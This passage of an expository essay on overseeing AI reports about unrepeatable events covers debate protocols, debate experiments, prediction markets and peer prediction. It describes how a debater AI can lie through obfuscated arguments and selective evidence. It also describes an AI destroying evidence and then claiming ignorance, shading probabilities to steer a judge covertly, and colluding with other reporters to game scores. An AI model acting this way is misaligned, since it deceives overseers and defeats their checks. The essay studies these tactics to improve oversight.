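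This is not a practical requirement, because the constants come from a worst-case proof that does not try to minimize the number of samples. The proof guarantees that the judge's estimate is within 1/1,200 of the true probability at least 98 percent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, gives the same guarantee with about 3.3 million samples. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. For ordinary purposes, an overseer might want to estimate a probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 trials are enough for that, whatever the probability is.

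A one-off event gives the judge only one sample. Suppose Alice honestly says that such an event had a 75 percent chance of happening. The judge's estimate from that sample is either 1 or 0, which differs from 0.75 by 0.25 or 0.75. The protocol rejects Alice's number if the difference is at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600 here, so Alice loses whether or not the event happened.

Asking more people does not create more trials. If the raw file from Tuesday survives, the chemist can show it to 185 colleagues and learn what fraction of them see a glow in it. That is a good way to settle what the file shows, but the protocol needs independent samples, and all 185 colleagues are looking at the same reading. If a faulty power supply produced the spike, they could all be wrong about whether there was a glow.

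She could also run 185 fresh samples, but those would be evidence about a different question. A problem that Irving and colleagues had left open in 2018, how to debate a simulation that contains chance, makes this clearer. If Alice could choose the random steps, she might report 100 coin tosses that all came up heads. A judge who checked only one toss would find it plausible, though the chance of the whole sequence is less than one in 10^30.

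In the 2023 version, the debaters produce each random step together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1, then they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.72 and 0.55 give 0.27. If Alice has said that a step comes out "yes" with probability 0.3, this step is a "yes", because 0.27 is below 0.3. Neither debater can steer the result if the other picks at random. The debate therefore settles how such a process usually turns out, but new random numbers cannot recover Tuesday's outcome, which the laboratory and the sample had already determined.

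### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Another drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must write out an argument a person could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if a version that another AI system could check is short. The halving method avoids this problem because the debaters write out only the parts they disagree about, but Bob then has to know which part is false.

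A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that neither side can find the mistake in it, even though both can tell there must be one. Barnes and Christiano (2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, after running debates between people.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob learns from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range, but he can only guess which. She then divides the range he picks into ten more, and he has to guess correctly every time.

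Researchers proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now only gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. If she has the direction right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. They continue with that claim in the next round.

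Suppose Alice has made ten sub-claims and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice has probably picked a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing from an argument that would have beaten Bob under the old rules.

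A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice. If all ten of her sub-claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them, he can still say that one is false. His probability for each sub-claim is then off by only 0.1, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion. To prevent this, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. For the chain of ten sub-claims, ρ is 10. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims only that a majority do, Bob would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the result, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

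If Alice cannot find a stable argument, she will usually lose, even if she is right. The protocol may therefore reject true claims that depend on a delicate argument, but instability does not help a liar. The 2025 preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the definition now uses each sub-claim's overall chance of being wrong.

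Until the last round, the rules only compare Bob's numbers with one another, so he would pass every comparison if he told a consistent false story. The last round therefore compares his remaining probability with the oracle's answer. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who catches him at the end gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

In the chemist's debate, the last question might be whether the detector registered light at 14:03. If the raw file is gone, the oracle can only be a person with an opinion. Bob then does best by predicting that opinion, just as the forecaster in the pump example did best by predicting what someone would write in the maintenance log.

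Barnes praised the technical work described in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her caution seems reasonable, since the result does not cover the arguments that were already hardest to check.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later simplified the method for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26 percent chance of picking a paper Alice lied about. If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse her conclusion, and Bob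 could win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

If a debate splits each claim into 99 sub-claims and goes down three levels, there are 970,299 questions at the bottom. With ρ at 4, Bob still has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of reaching a lie. Repeating the debate about 191 times would give him a 95 percent chance of reaching one at least once. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only a good average.

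Each of those debates still ends with a question to the oracle. Li and colleagues also prove that some such questions are unavoidable, even when the judge has every advantage, including an honest Bob who works with her. If she and Bob ask the oracle m questions about an argument with d levels, there is always some false claim that they accept almost as often as the true one, provided Alice says the same things in both cases. The two acceptance rates differ by at most m/ρ^d, so they are equal if the judge and Bob ask no questions.

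### Arguing from the traces that remain

A defender of debate could reply that there is usually more to argue about than the event itself. Sample 15 has dissolved, but there may be a raw file, a reading from the empty holder, a record of the room's lamps and some residue in the acid. Alice can say that the file shows a spike, Bob can say that a lamp caused it, and Alice can point to the lamp record. Each step relies on something the chemist can examine, so the threat works again.

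The reply is correct but incomplete, and it identifies an advantage over searching the records alone. The chemist might never think of the lamps, but Bob has good reason to, because he wins by finding a record that contradicts Alice's story. If a false story conflicts with the facts in several places, Bob will probably find something to show, as long as the traces survive independently.

But he can count on this only if Alice does not know which traces survived. If she does, she can tell a story that is false only where no traces remain. The AI system that ran the experiment probably knows which traces survived, especially if it chose what to delete. This is another reason to save a random sample of the files it deletes. Debate adds an opponent who can use those files, but it is not a substitute for them.

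The debaters also choose which true things to show. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes how a debater can convey information about some other question by adjusting its probabilities by amounts too small to lose the debate. Each round may convey very little, but the information adds up over many rounds. A correct verdict that the sample glowed therefore does not limit what else the debate leads the chemist to believe, such as which compound was responsible.

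### Admitting that nobody knows

If the surviving evidence does not settle a claim, an honest debater should say so. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could claim ignorance on every question and never lose.

A board game shows how a debater might justify her ignorance. Alice says that the game is too long for a debate of 100 moves to settle. To test this, she and Bob play up to 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins in time, he has refuted her claim; otherwise, she has justified her ignorance.

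Debaters can similarly argue about whether evidence has been lost, even though they cannot debate the event itself. Alice says that no surviving record shows whether sample 15 glowed, and Bob can refute her by producing one. If he fails, the chemist learns that a capable opponent with a reason to search found nothing, which is useful but does not prove that no such record exists.

The newer protocols handle this kind of claim badly. If Alice defends it record by record, her conclusion depends on no record mentioning the event. With 1,000 records, ρ is 1,000, and under the rules of Li and colleagues Bob could win by pointing out how sensitive her argument is. The original game suits her better because Bob has to produce a record that mentions the event.

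Rewarding admissions of ignorance also gives an AI system an incentive to destroy evidence. A system likely to lose an argument over a file could delete the file and then truthfully say that nobody can know what was in it. Courts face the same problem, and some let a jury assume that destroyed evidence would have hurt whoever destroyed it. The chemist could apply a similar rule to any file the system deleted without good reason, but not to the sample, because dissolving it was part of the procedure.

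The judge also cannot easily tell whether debaters admit ignorance as often as they should. Irving and colleagues point out that a judge would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. She might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but did not, if the opponent could not prove that the debater did not know.

If the chemist has to name a winner anyway, she is guessing, and her guess does further harm if a developer trains on it. Lechner and colleagues compare learning from debates with ordinary learning from labelled examples, where a good method's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. For debate, they construct problems in which a learner with a perfect judge needs to make at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. Not every problem behaves this way, but a developer can't easily tell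 which ones do. The chemist would do better to declare the debate over sample 15 a draw and keep it out of the training data.

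## What debate experiments show when the judge cannot see the sources

The dispute over sample 15 is an extreme case, because neither debater can show the chemist anything. Researchers have measured how well judges do when they have more evidence than that, and sometimes when they have almost as little. In most of these experiments, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question whose answer the researchers know, and the judge picks one. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy with that of a judge who hears from nobody, or of one who questions a single adviser that may be defending the wrong answer, a setup called consultancy.

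The oldest measurement is the 2018 digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge was a small neural network. Its accuracy was 59.4 percent when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 percent when it saw six pixels that the debaters chose but could not alter. Part of that gain came from rules that made the lying debater name its false digit in advance, so the judge chose between two digits instead of ten. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and the judge considered all ten, accuracy was 74.4 percent.

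The debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. The judge often mistook a 5 for an 8, probably because the honest debater could not show the empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke. A debater who may quote only single entries from a log has the same difficulty when the truth depends on an entry being absent.

### When the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong AI model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model then read the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers wanted to know whether these verdicts would be accurate enough to use as training rewards, but they did not train a model on them.

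Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic to the first model's defence of its own answer raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, though a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of the three. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

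In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, taking the objection on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that a critic may not help the chemist, who has no way to check an objection about a glow that left no trace. Further rounds of argument would have added little, since a single critique gave almost all the benefit.

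An earlier and broader comparison had found debate less effective. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. The researchers also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, 12 about logic and 12 about general knowledge. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that should have decided the debate. In one of the general knowledge debates, no judge could have decided correctly without verified information from outside the debate.

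### Quotations that debaters cannot fake

Debate has worked best when the debaters can quote a text that the judge does not have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The website highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word, but anything else a debater wrote could be false.

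*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and the researchers warned the judge in the instructions not to trust any other quotation. Kenton and colleagues used a similar check for the three sets of questions where the text was hidden from the judge.

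| Debaters or adviser | Judges | Judge alone | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time, and Michael and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for people is about the same. Human judges of debates came within nine points of that ceiling after seeing an average of 3.5 percent of the story. Judges who instead questioned a human adviser saw 5.8 percent and did worse. The opposing debater therefore contributed something besides quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can believe an unquoted claim if the other debater doesn't dispute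 it, which is how a single hidden pixel supported a long argument in the cat-and-dog game.

Debate with GPT-4 produced no gain in 2023, partly because the model quoted little and repeated itself. Khan and colleagues got better results by having the model write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. More importantly, they found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found only a weak improvement with better debaters, so the effect may depend on the kind of question.

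In these experiments, when the text was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with a single adviser or no help. But every judge did better still by reading the text. So if the chemist is allowed to open a surviving file, she should read it before listening to anyone argue about it.

The comparison with a single adviser favors debate, because the researchers made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' human experiment, judges were right in 74 percent of the adviser sessions overall and in about 60 percent of those with a lying adviser, so they must have been right in about 88 percent of those with an honest one. If the adviser lied in a fraction f of cases and judges behaved the same way, their accuracy would be 0.88 − 0.28f. At f = 1/7, this equals the 84 percent accuracy judges reached with debate, so they would have been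 more accurate with a single adviser who lied less often than that.

Kenton and colleagues tested a more realistic adviser, which defended the answer it thought correct and was right on 88 percent of the hidden-text questions. Judges were more accurate overall with this adviser than with a debate. On the 12 percent it got wrong, however, they usually accepted its answer, whereas with a debate they more often noticed the mistake. An overseer who has good grounds to trust a system on most questions may therefore prefer to hear it alone, but debate is more useful when the overseer doesn't know how often the system is wrong.

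### True evidence, chosen to mislead

The lying advisers in the human experiment could not invent quotations, but they still deceived their judges 40 percent of the time, largely by leaving out evidence. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent can supply what the liar omits, but only if the opponent finds it. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater failed to present an important piece of evidence.

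Length limits also help the liar. Suppose 40 passages in a story bear on a question, 30 favouring the true answer and 10 the false one. If each debater may quote three, the judge sees three genuine passages on each side and cannot tell that the story favours the true answer three to one. Without an opponent, the liar would show her three passages for the false answer and none against it. If software instead drew six of the 40 passages at random, most of the six would favour the true answer about 85 percent of the time, and most would favour the false answer less than 3 percent of the time. None of these experiments gave the judge a random sample alongside the debaters' choices, though adding one would take little effort wherever a text survives.

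Selection can do harm even when the verdict is right. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), for example, a debater shades its probability estimates to convey something about another question. In the paper's mathematical model, the information conveyed is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the shading. A debater who halves the shading to avoid being caught therefore needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. The paper proposes that the opponent also look for estimates that lean the same way over many consecutive rounds, a pattern that checking any single round would miss. This makes more work for the judge and limits how much the debater can convey, but does not stop it entirely. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unknown how far real debaters could steer a human judge this way.

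A stricter standard for evidence would exclude most of what persuades a judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a single AI system. They count an answer as evidence only if it comes with a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system says. Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements, an organiser who checks one at random has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding any conflict. A faulty schedule would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing 59 such checks, each chosen at random from all 20. The system's explanations may help her decide what to ask next, but they do not count as evidence.

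Verifying quotations does not meet this standard. A program that compares each quotation with the story will always detect an invented one, but a liar can support a false answer with real quotations, so nobody knows how often the check will reveal a false answer.

### When the judge must take the evidence on trust

In one test, Khan and colleagues removed the guarantee and kept the rest of the design. GPT-4 Turbo debated before an AI judge using only arguments, only quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, so for this judge the arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could make up another version of the story and the judge would have no way to find out.

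In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on public facts instead of fiction. GPT-4o received reference sources and argued about 121 statements on COVID-19, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The 68 judges heard the debaters' accounts of those sources. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The correct answers came from journal articles.

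Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser barely changed it, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The adviser was a risk mainly to judges who had started with the right answer. In 140 sessions, an adviser argued for a false answer to a judge who had initially chosen the true one, and about half of those judges changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of all sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Debate's advantage over the adviser was much smaller among sceptics, at 4.7 points, and could have been due to chance.

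AI judges did at least as well as people after these debates. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.8 percent as an ordinary judge and 78.5 percent when it played a participant with a given background that the debaters knew. Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges on climate claims, to see whether the method worked beyond one disease.

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study started at a similar accuracy, 60 percent, but improved by 28 points, compared with seven for these judges. The questions and debaters were different, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to missing quotations, but it is consistent with the result of the test with arguments alone.

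The judges had even less evidence in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). It had no special source to quote and relied on what it had learned in training. Each human judge saw one debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

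The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The judges happened to start below 50 percent accuracy, so if the debate had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points of the 16-point gain. The remaining gain is modest. Groups of judges did better under weighted voting, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and seemed to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss their answers in panels. On panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even if they had been more confident. On diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.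 An overseer may therefore be unable to rely on several copies of one model to correct each other's verdicts.

### Which results apply to a claim with no evidence and no answer key

The researchers could measure these accuracies only because they could check the judge's answers against the digit's label, the question writer's answer, a set of test cases or a journal article. Nobody has such an answer key for sample 15, so none of these accuracies is an estimate of how often the chemist would be right about it.

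The harm done by a lone adviser is the finding most likely to apply to someone overseeing AI claims about an event that cannot be checked again. It appeared with both human and AI advisers, with and without verified quotations, and it can occur when no evidence survives. The overseer should therefore give very little weight to a confident account from the only system that saw the event, however well it answers her questions.

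The benefit of debate is harder to transfer to the chemist's case, because the judges in the experiments on public facts could compare each story with what they already knew. Someone who has heard of Concorde will doubt a debater who says that supersonic airliners never existed, but general knowledge is almost no help in judging whether one sample glowed for two seconds. The test by Khan and colleagues with arguments alone is closer to the chemist's case, since both debaters had seen something that the judge had not and neither could show it. But it used only AI judges, and its debaters argued about whole stories, which give a liar many more chances to contradict himself than a two-second glow does.

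The experiments may also overstate how well debate would work against a capable liar. Judges rejected GPT-4's answer 87 percent of the time when it defended a wrong one, but accepted its answer only 74 percent of the time when it defended a right one, probably because it lied clumsily. Khan and colleagues noticed that models assigned the wrong answer often conceded. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, and a system trained to win debates might concede less often. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which such training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

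### An experiment with a deleted recording

A direct test would have to keep the evidence out of the debate but available for scoring. Researchers could film 260 short scenes at a laboratory bench, using a random number to decide whether the sample in each scene glows, so that a judge who hasn't heard the debate can only guess. Two AI models watch the scene. The researchers then publish a hash of the recording, lock the original away and delete every copy that the judge or the debaters could reach. A second random number decides which debater must defend the truth. After the debate, the judge states a probability, and the researchers score it against the locked recording with the logarithmic rule. The debaters' reward must depend only on the judge, because in real use there would be no recording to base it on.

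The same scenes could serve for several versions of the debate, each with new judges:

| What the judge can examine | What the debaters know | What the version would test |
|---|---|---|
| Three still images chosen by each debater, checked against the recording | That they can show images | Whether verified images help as much as verified quotations |
| A lamp record and a second detector's file, each kept in a random half of the scenes | That some traces survive, but not which | Whether the risk of exposure deters lies |
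| The same traces | Exactly which traces survive | Whether a liar can fit a story to the gaps |
| Nothing | That nothing survives | Whether argument alone is any use |

Each version would also need a group of judges who question a single adviser. With 260 debates, the researchers would have about a 90 percent chance of distinguishing 60 percent accuracy from the 50 percent expected from guessing. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 60 percent accuracy in one version from 70 percent in another, they would need about 360 debates in each.

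The most important measurement would be how the judge's accuracy changes in the last version as the debaters improve. The researchers could repeat it with the most persuasive of 16 arguments, as Khan and colleagues did, and then with models trained to win. If accuracy starts at 60 percent and falls towards 50 as the debaters get better, the judge succeeded early on because the debaters lied badly, and an overseer should give no weight to a debate in which neither side can offer evidence. If accuracy rises, false stories are in some way hard to tell even when nobody can expose them, and debate would be worth using on claims like the chemist's.

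A good result would have to be interpreted more cautiously than a bad one. Models have learned that experiments usually have an answer key, and a debater that suspects someone kept the recording may lie less boldly than it would about an event only it observed.

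## Paying for truthful reports when no outcome will be known

A debate leaves the judge to decide whose story to believe. Economists have tried to avoid that decision by paying for reports in a way that makes the truth the most profitable answer. For an AI system, the payment can be a reward in training or a score that decides which system gets the next job. A proper scoring rule works for the pump because everyone will know by June whether it failed. Nobody will ever know whether sample 15 glowed, so the payment for that report has to depend on something else, in practice other reports.

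### How a prediction market settles

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents suggests that traders collectively give the event about a 70 percent chance, since anyone who thinks it more likely can expect to profit by buying.

Many research markets use the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule instead of contracts. Each trader in turn states a probability. Once the outcome is known, she receives the logarithm of the probability she gave it, minus the logarithm of the probability the previous trader gave it. A trader who moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7 earns ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, if the event happens and loses 0.51 if it does not. The intermediate terms cancel when these payments are added together, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the logarithms of the final and opening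 probabilities. A yes-or-no market that opens at 0.5 therefore costs the sponsor at most ln 2, or 0.69, however many people trade.

All of these payments depend on resolution, the step in which somebody declares the outcome. That can go wrong even for public events. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tests a betting strategy based on language models, excludes a market about which AI model would rank first on 30 April 2026, because the rules did not specify whose ranking counted. On the exchange Polymarket, a trader can challenge a proposed outcome by staking money, and a vote weighted by stakes then settles the dispute. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) puts the trading volume of disputed Polymarket markets at about $972 million. Language models can also settle markets. One such system was right on 99.7 percent of sports questions but only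 84 to 85 percent of those on politics and cryptocurrency, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

Traders profit by predicting the declared outcome rather than the event itself. If the chemist opened a market on sample 15, she would have to declare the outcome herself, so the traders would bet on her opinion.

### Deaths if the policy is adopted

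In a conditional market, bets count only if a second event happens. Traders might bet on the number of deaths from an outbreak if the government adopts a health policy, and get their money back if it does not. A second market covers deaths if the government does nothing. The difference between the two prices can misstate the effect of the policy. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) point out in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that a policy that works can look harmful, because governments may adopt it only when many people are dying.

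Suppose severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely. A severe one kills 1,000 people without the policy and 800 with it, and a mild one kills 200 without it and 160 with it. The government adopts the policy in nine out of ten severe outbreaks and one out of ten mild ones. Well-informed traders will expect 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 160, or 736 deaths, if the government adopts the policy, and 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 200, or 280, if it does not. The policy prevents a fifth of deaths in either kind of outbreak, yet expected deaths are more than twice as high if it is adopted. Both prices are correct, but they reflect what adoption would reveal about the outbreak as well as what the policy would do.

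One proposed remedy is to let the market make the decision, so that officials' private knowledge does not affect it. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this also fails. Suppose traders bet on two coins landing heads, and a sponsor will flip the coin whose bets have the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A trader should pay more for a bet on B, although A is more likely to land heads. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, the price of the bet will fall and she will get her money back, and if they discover that it always lands heads, she will win.

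Hanson replied that prices will converge on whichever estimate wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should want that estimate. Another commenter argued that the distortion disappears once a trader's own bid could cause the flip, so the market might still choose the best option even if the price of an unlikely one is wrong. Neither reply shows that the price equals the effect of the decision. An older post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gives an example of a society that makes the wrong choice by following such prices.

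Randomisation solves the problem. If the government decides one case in a hundred by lottery, and only bets on those cases count, adoption gives bettors no information about how severe the outbreak is. But someone has to accept a random decision on a matter of life and death, and a lottery cannot be held for a decision already made. A market on whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended if released cannot pay anyone because, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) explain in *Self-resolving information markets*, the condition can never come true.

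### Scoring one report by another

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it helps predict other reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for cases like product reviews, where nobody ever announces the true quality.

Paying reviewers only for agreeing with each other would fail. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has an 85 percent chance of liking a good one and a 45 percent chance of liking a bad one. A buyer who dislikes the product should think worse of it, but she still gives the next buyer a 54 percent chance of liking it. If she is paid only for matching the next buyer's report, she will say she liked it.

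Miller and colleagues instead have a central computer use her report to predict the next buyer's. If she reports that she disliked the product, the computer gives the next buyer a 54 percent chance of liking it, and if she reports that she liked it, 71 percent. The computer then applies a proper scoring rule, using the next buyer's actual report in place of the outcome. Her score is the logarithm of the probability the computer gave to that report. Because she disliked the product, she believes the next buyer has a 54 percent chance of liking it, so she expects a score of −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she lies.

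This argument assumes that the next buyer will be honest, which makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. But if buyers report one after another, the last has no later report to be scored against, so she has no incentive to be honest. The buyer before her then has no reliable report to predict, and the incentive can fail for each earlier buyer in turn. Miller and colleagues fix this by scoring the last three buyers against one another in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all three have answered. Computing the scores also requires knowing in advance how often buyers like good and bad products. A review site could estimate this from past reviews, but a one-off event has no such history.

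*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids the need for this knowledge by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. For example, if 30 percent say yes when everyone predicted 20 percent, each yes earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so a respondent can do best by giving her true opinion even if she believes she is in a minority. The method needs many respondents who each know something about the question, so it suits a survey of patients who took the same drug better than a question about one dissolved sample.

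Later versions of peer prediction also subtract what the scorer could have predicted without the report. A reporter's score is

log P(other's answer given mine) − log P(other's answer).

Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and two honest reporters agree 80 percent of the time. If the answers match, the reporter earns ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If they differ, she gets ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. Her average score then depends on what both reporters do:

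| First reporter | Second reporter | Answers match | First reporter's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 80% | 0.19 |
| Swaps yes and no | Honest | 20% | −0.64 |
| Always says yes | Honest | 50% | −0.22 |
| Swaps yes and no | Swaps yes and no | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always says yes | Always says yes | 100% | 0.47 |

A reporter who lies while the other is honest does badly, and so does one who answers without looking. But two reporters who always say yes earn more than two honest ones, as long as the scorer keeps using the original probabilities. If the scorer updates them to reflect the constant yeses, both probabilities in the formula eventually equal one and the score falls to zero.

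Updating does not help against reporters who all swap yes and no, because their answers agree as often as honest answers would. If the scorer knows that the true answer is yes only 10 percent of the time, it can detect the swap when 90 percent of the reports are yes. If yes and no are equally likely, the reports alone won't reveal it. The scorer could include questions with known answers, but reporters who recognise those questions can answer them honestly and swap the rest.

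### Training a model without an answer key

A small language model can replace the central computer. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had several models, the participants, answer the same question at length. A weaker model, the expert, estimated the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read received a score equal to the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

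In their training experiment, the researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them told to deceive, answer questions from a collection of 37,079 in 85 subjects. An expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. The researchers trained the less accurate model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. They used the correct answers only to measure the result. Training on a judge model's direct verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

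Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest from deceptive answers. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participant was more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers explain this by analogy with a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from an informant, but one who cannot must rely on the testimony. A misleading informant therefore does much more damage to the second juror's predictions and earns a much lower score.

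The same reasoning implies that strong experts should do worse, and in one comparison they did. The correlation between a participant's score and whether its answer was correct was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one. A seven-billion-parameter judge that assessed the answers directly reached 0.24. Such correlations are always low when answers are marked only right or wrong, but that does not explain the negative sign. An overseer who has a trustworthy judge nearly as capable as the participants should therefore have the judge assess the answers directly.

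Results also varied with which expert model the researchers paired with which participant model. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of them, depending on the pairing. The researchers recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. That is sensible, but the overseer then has to assume that the same expert will be best on questions without known answers.

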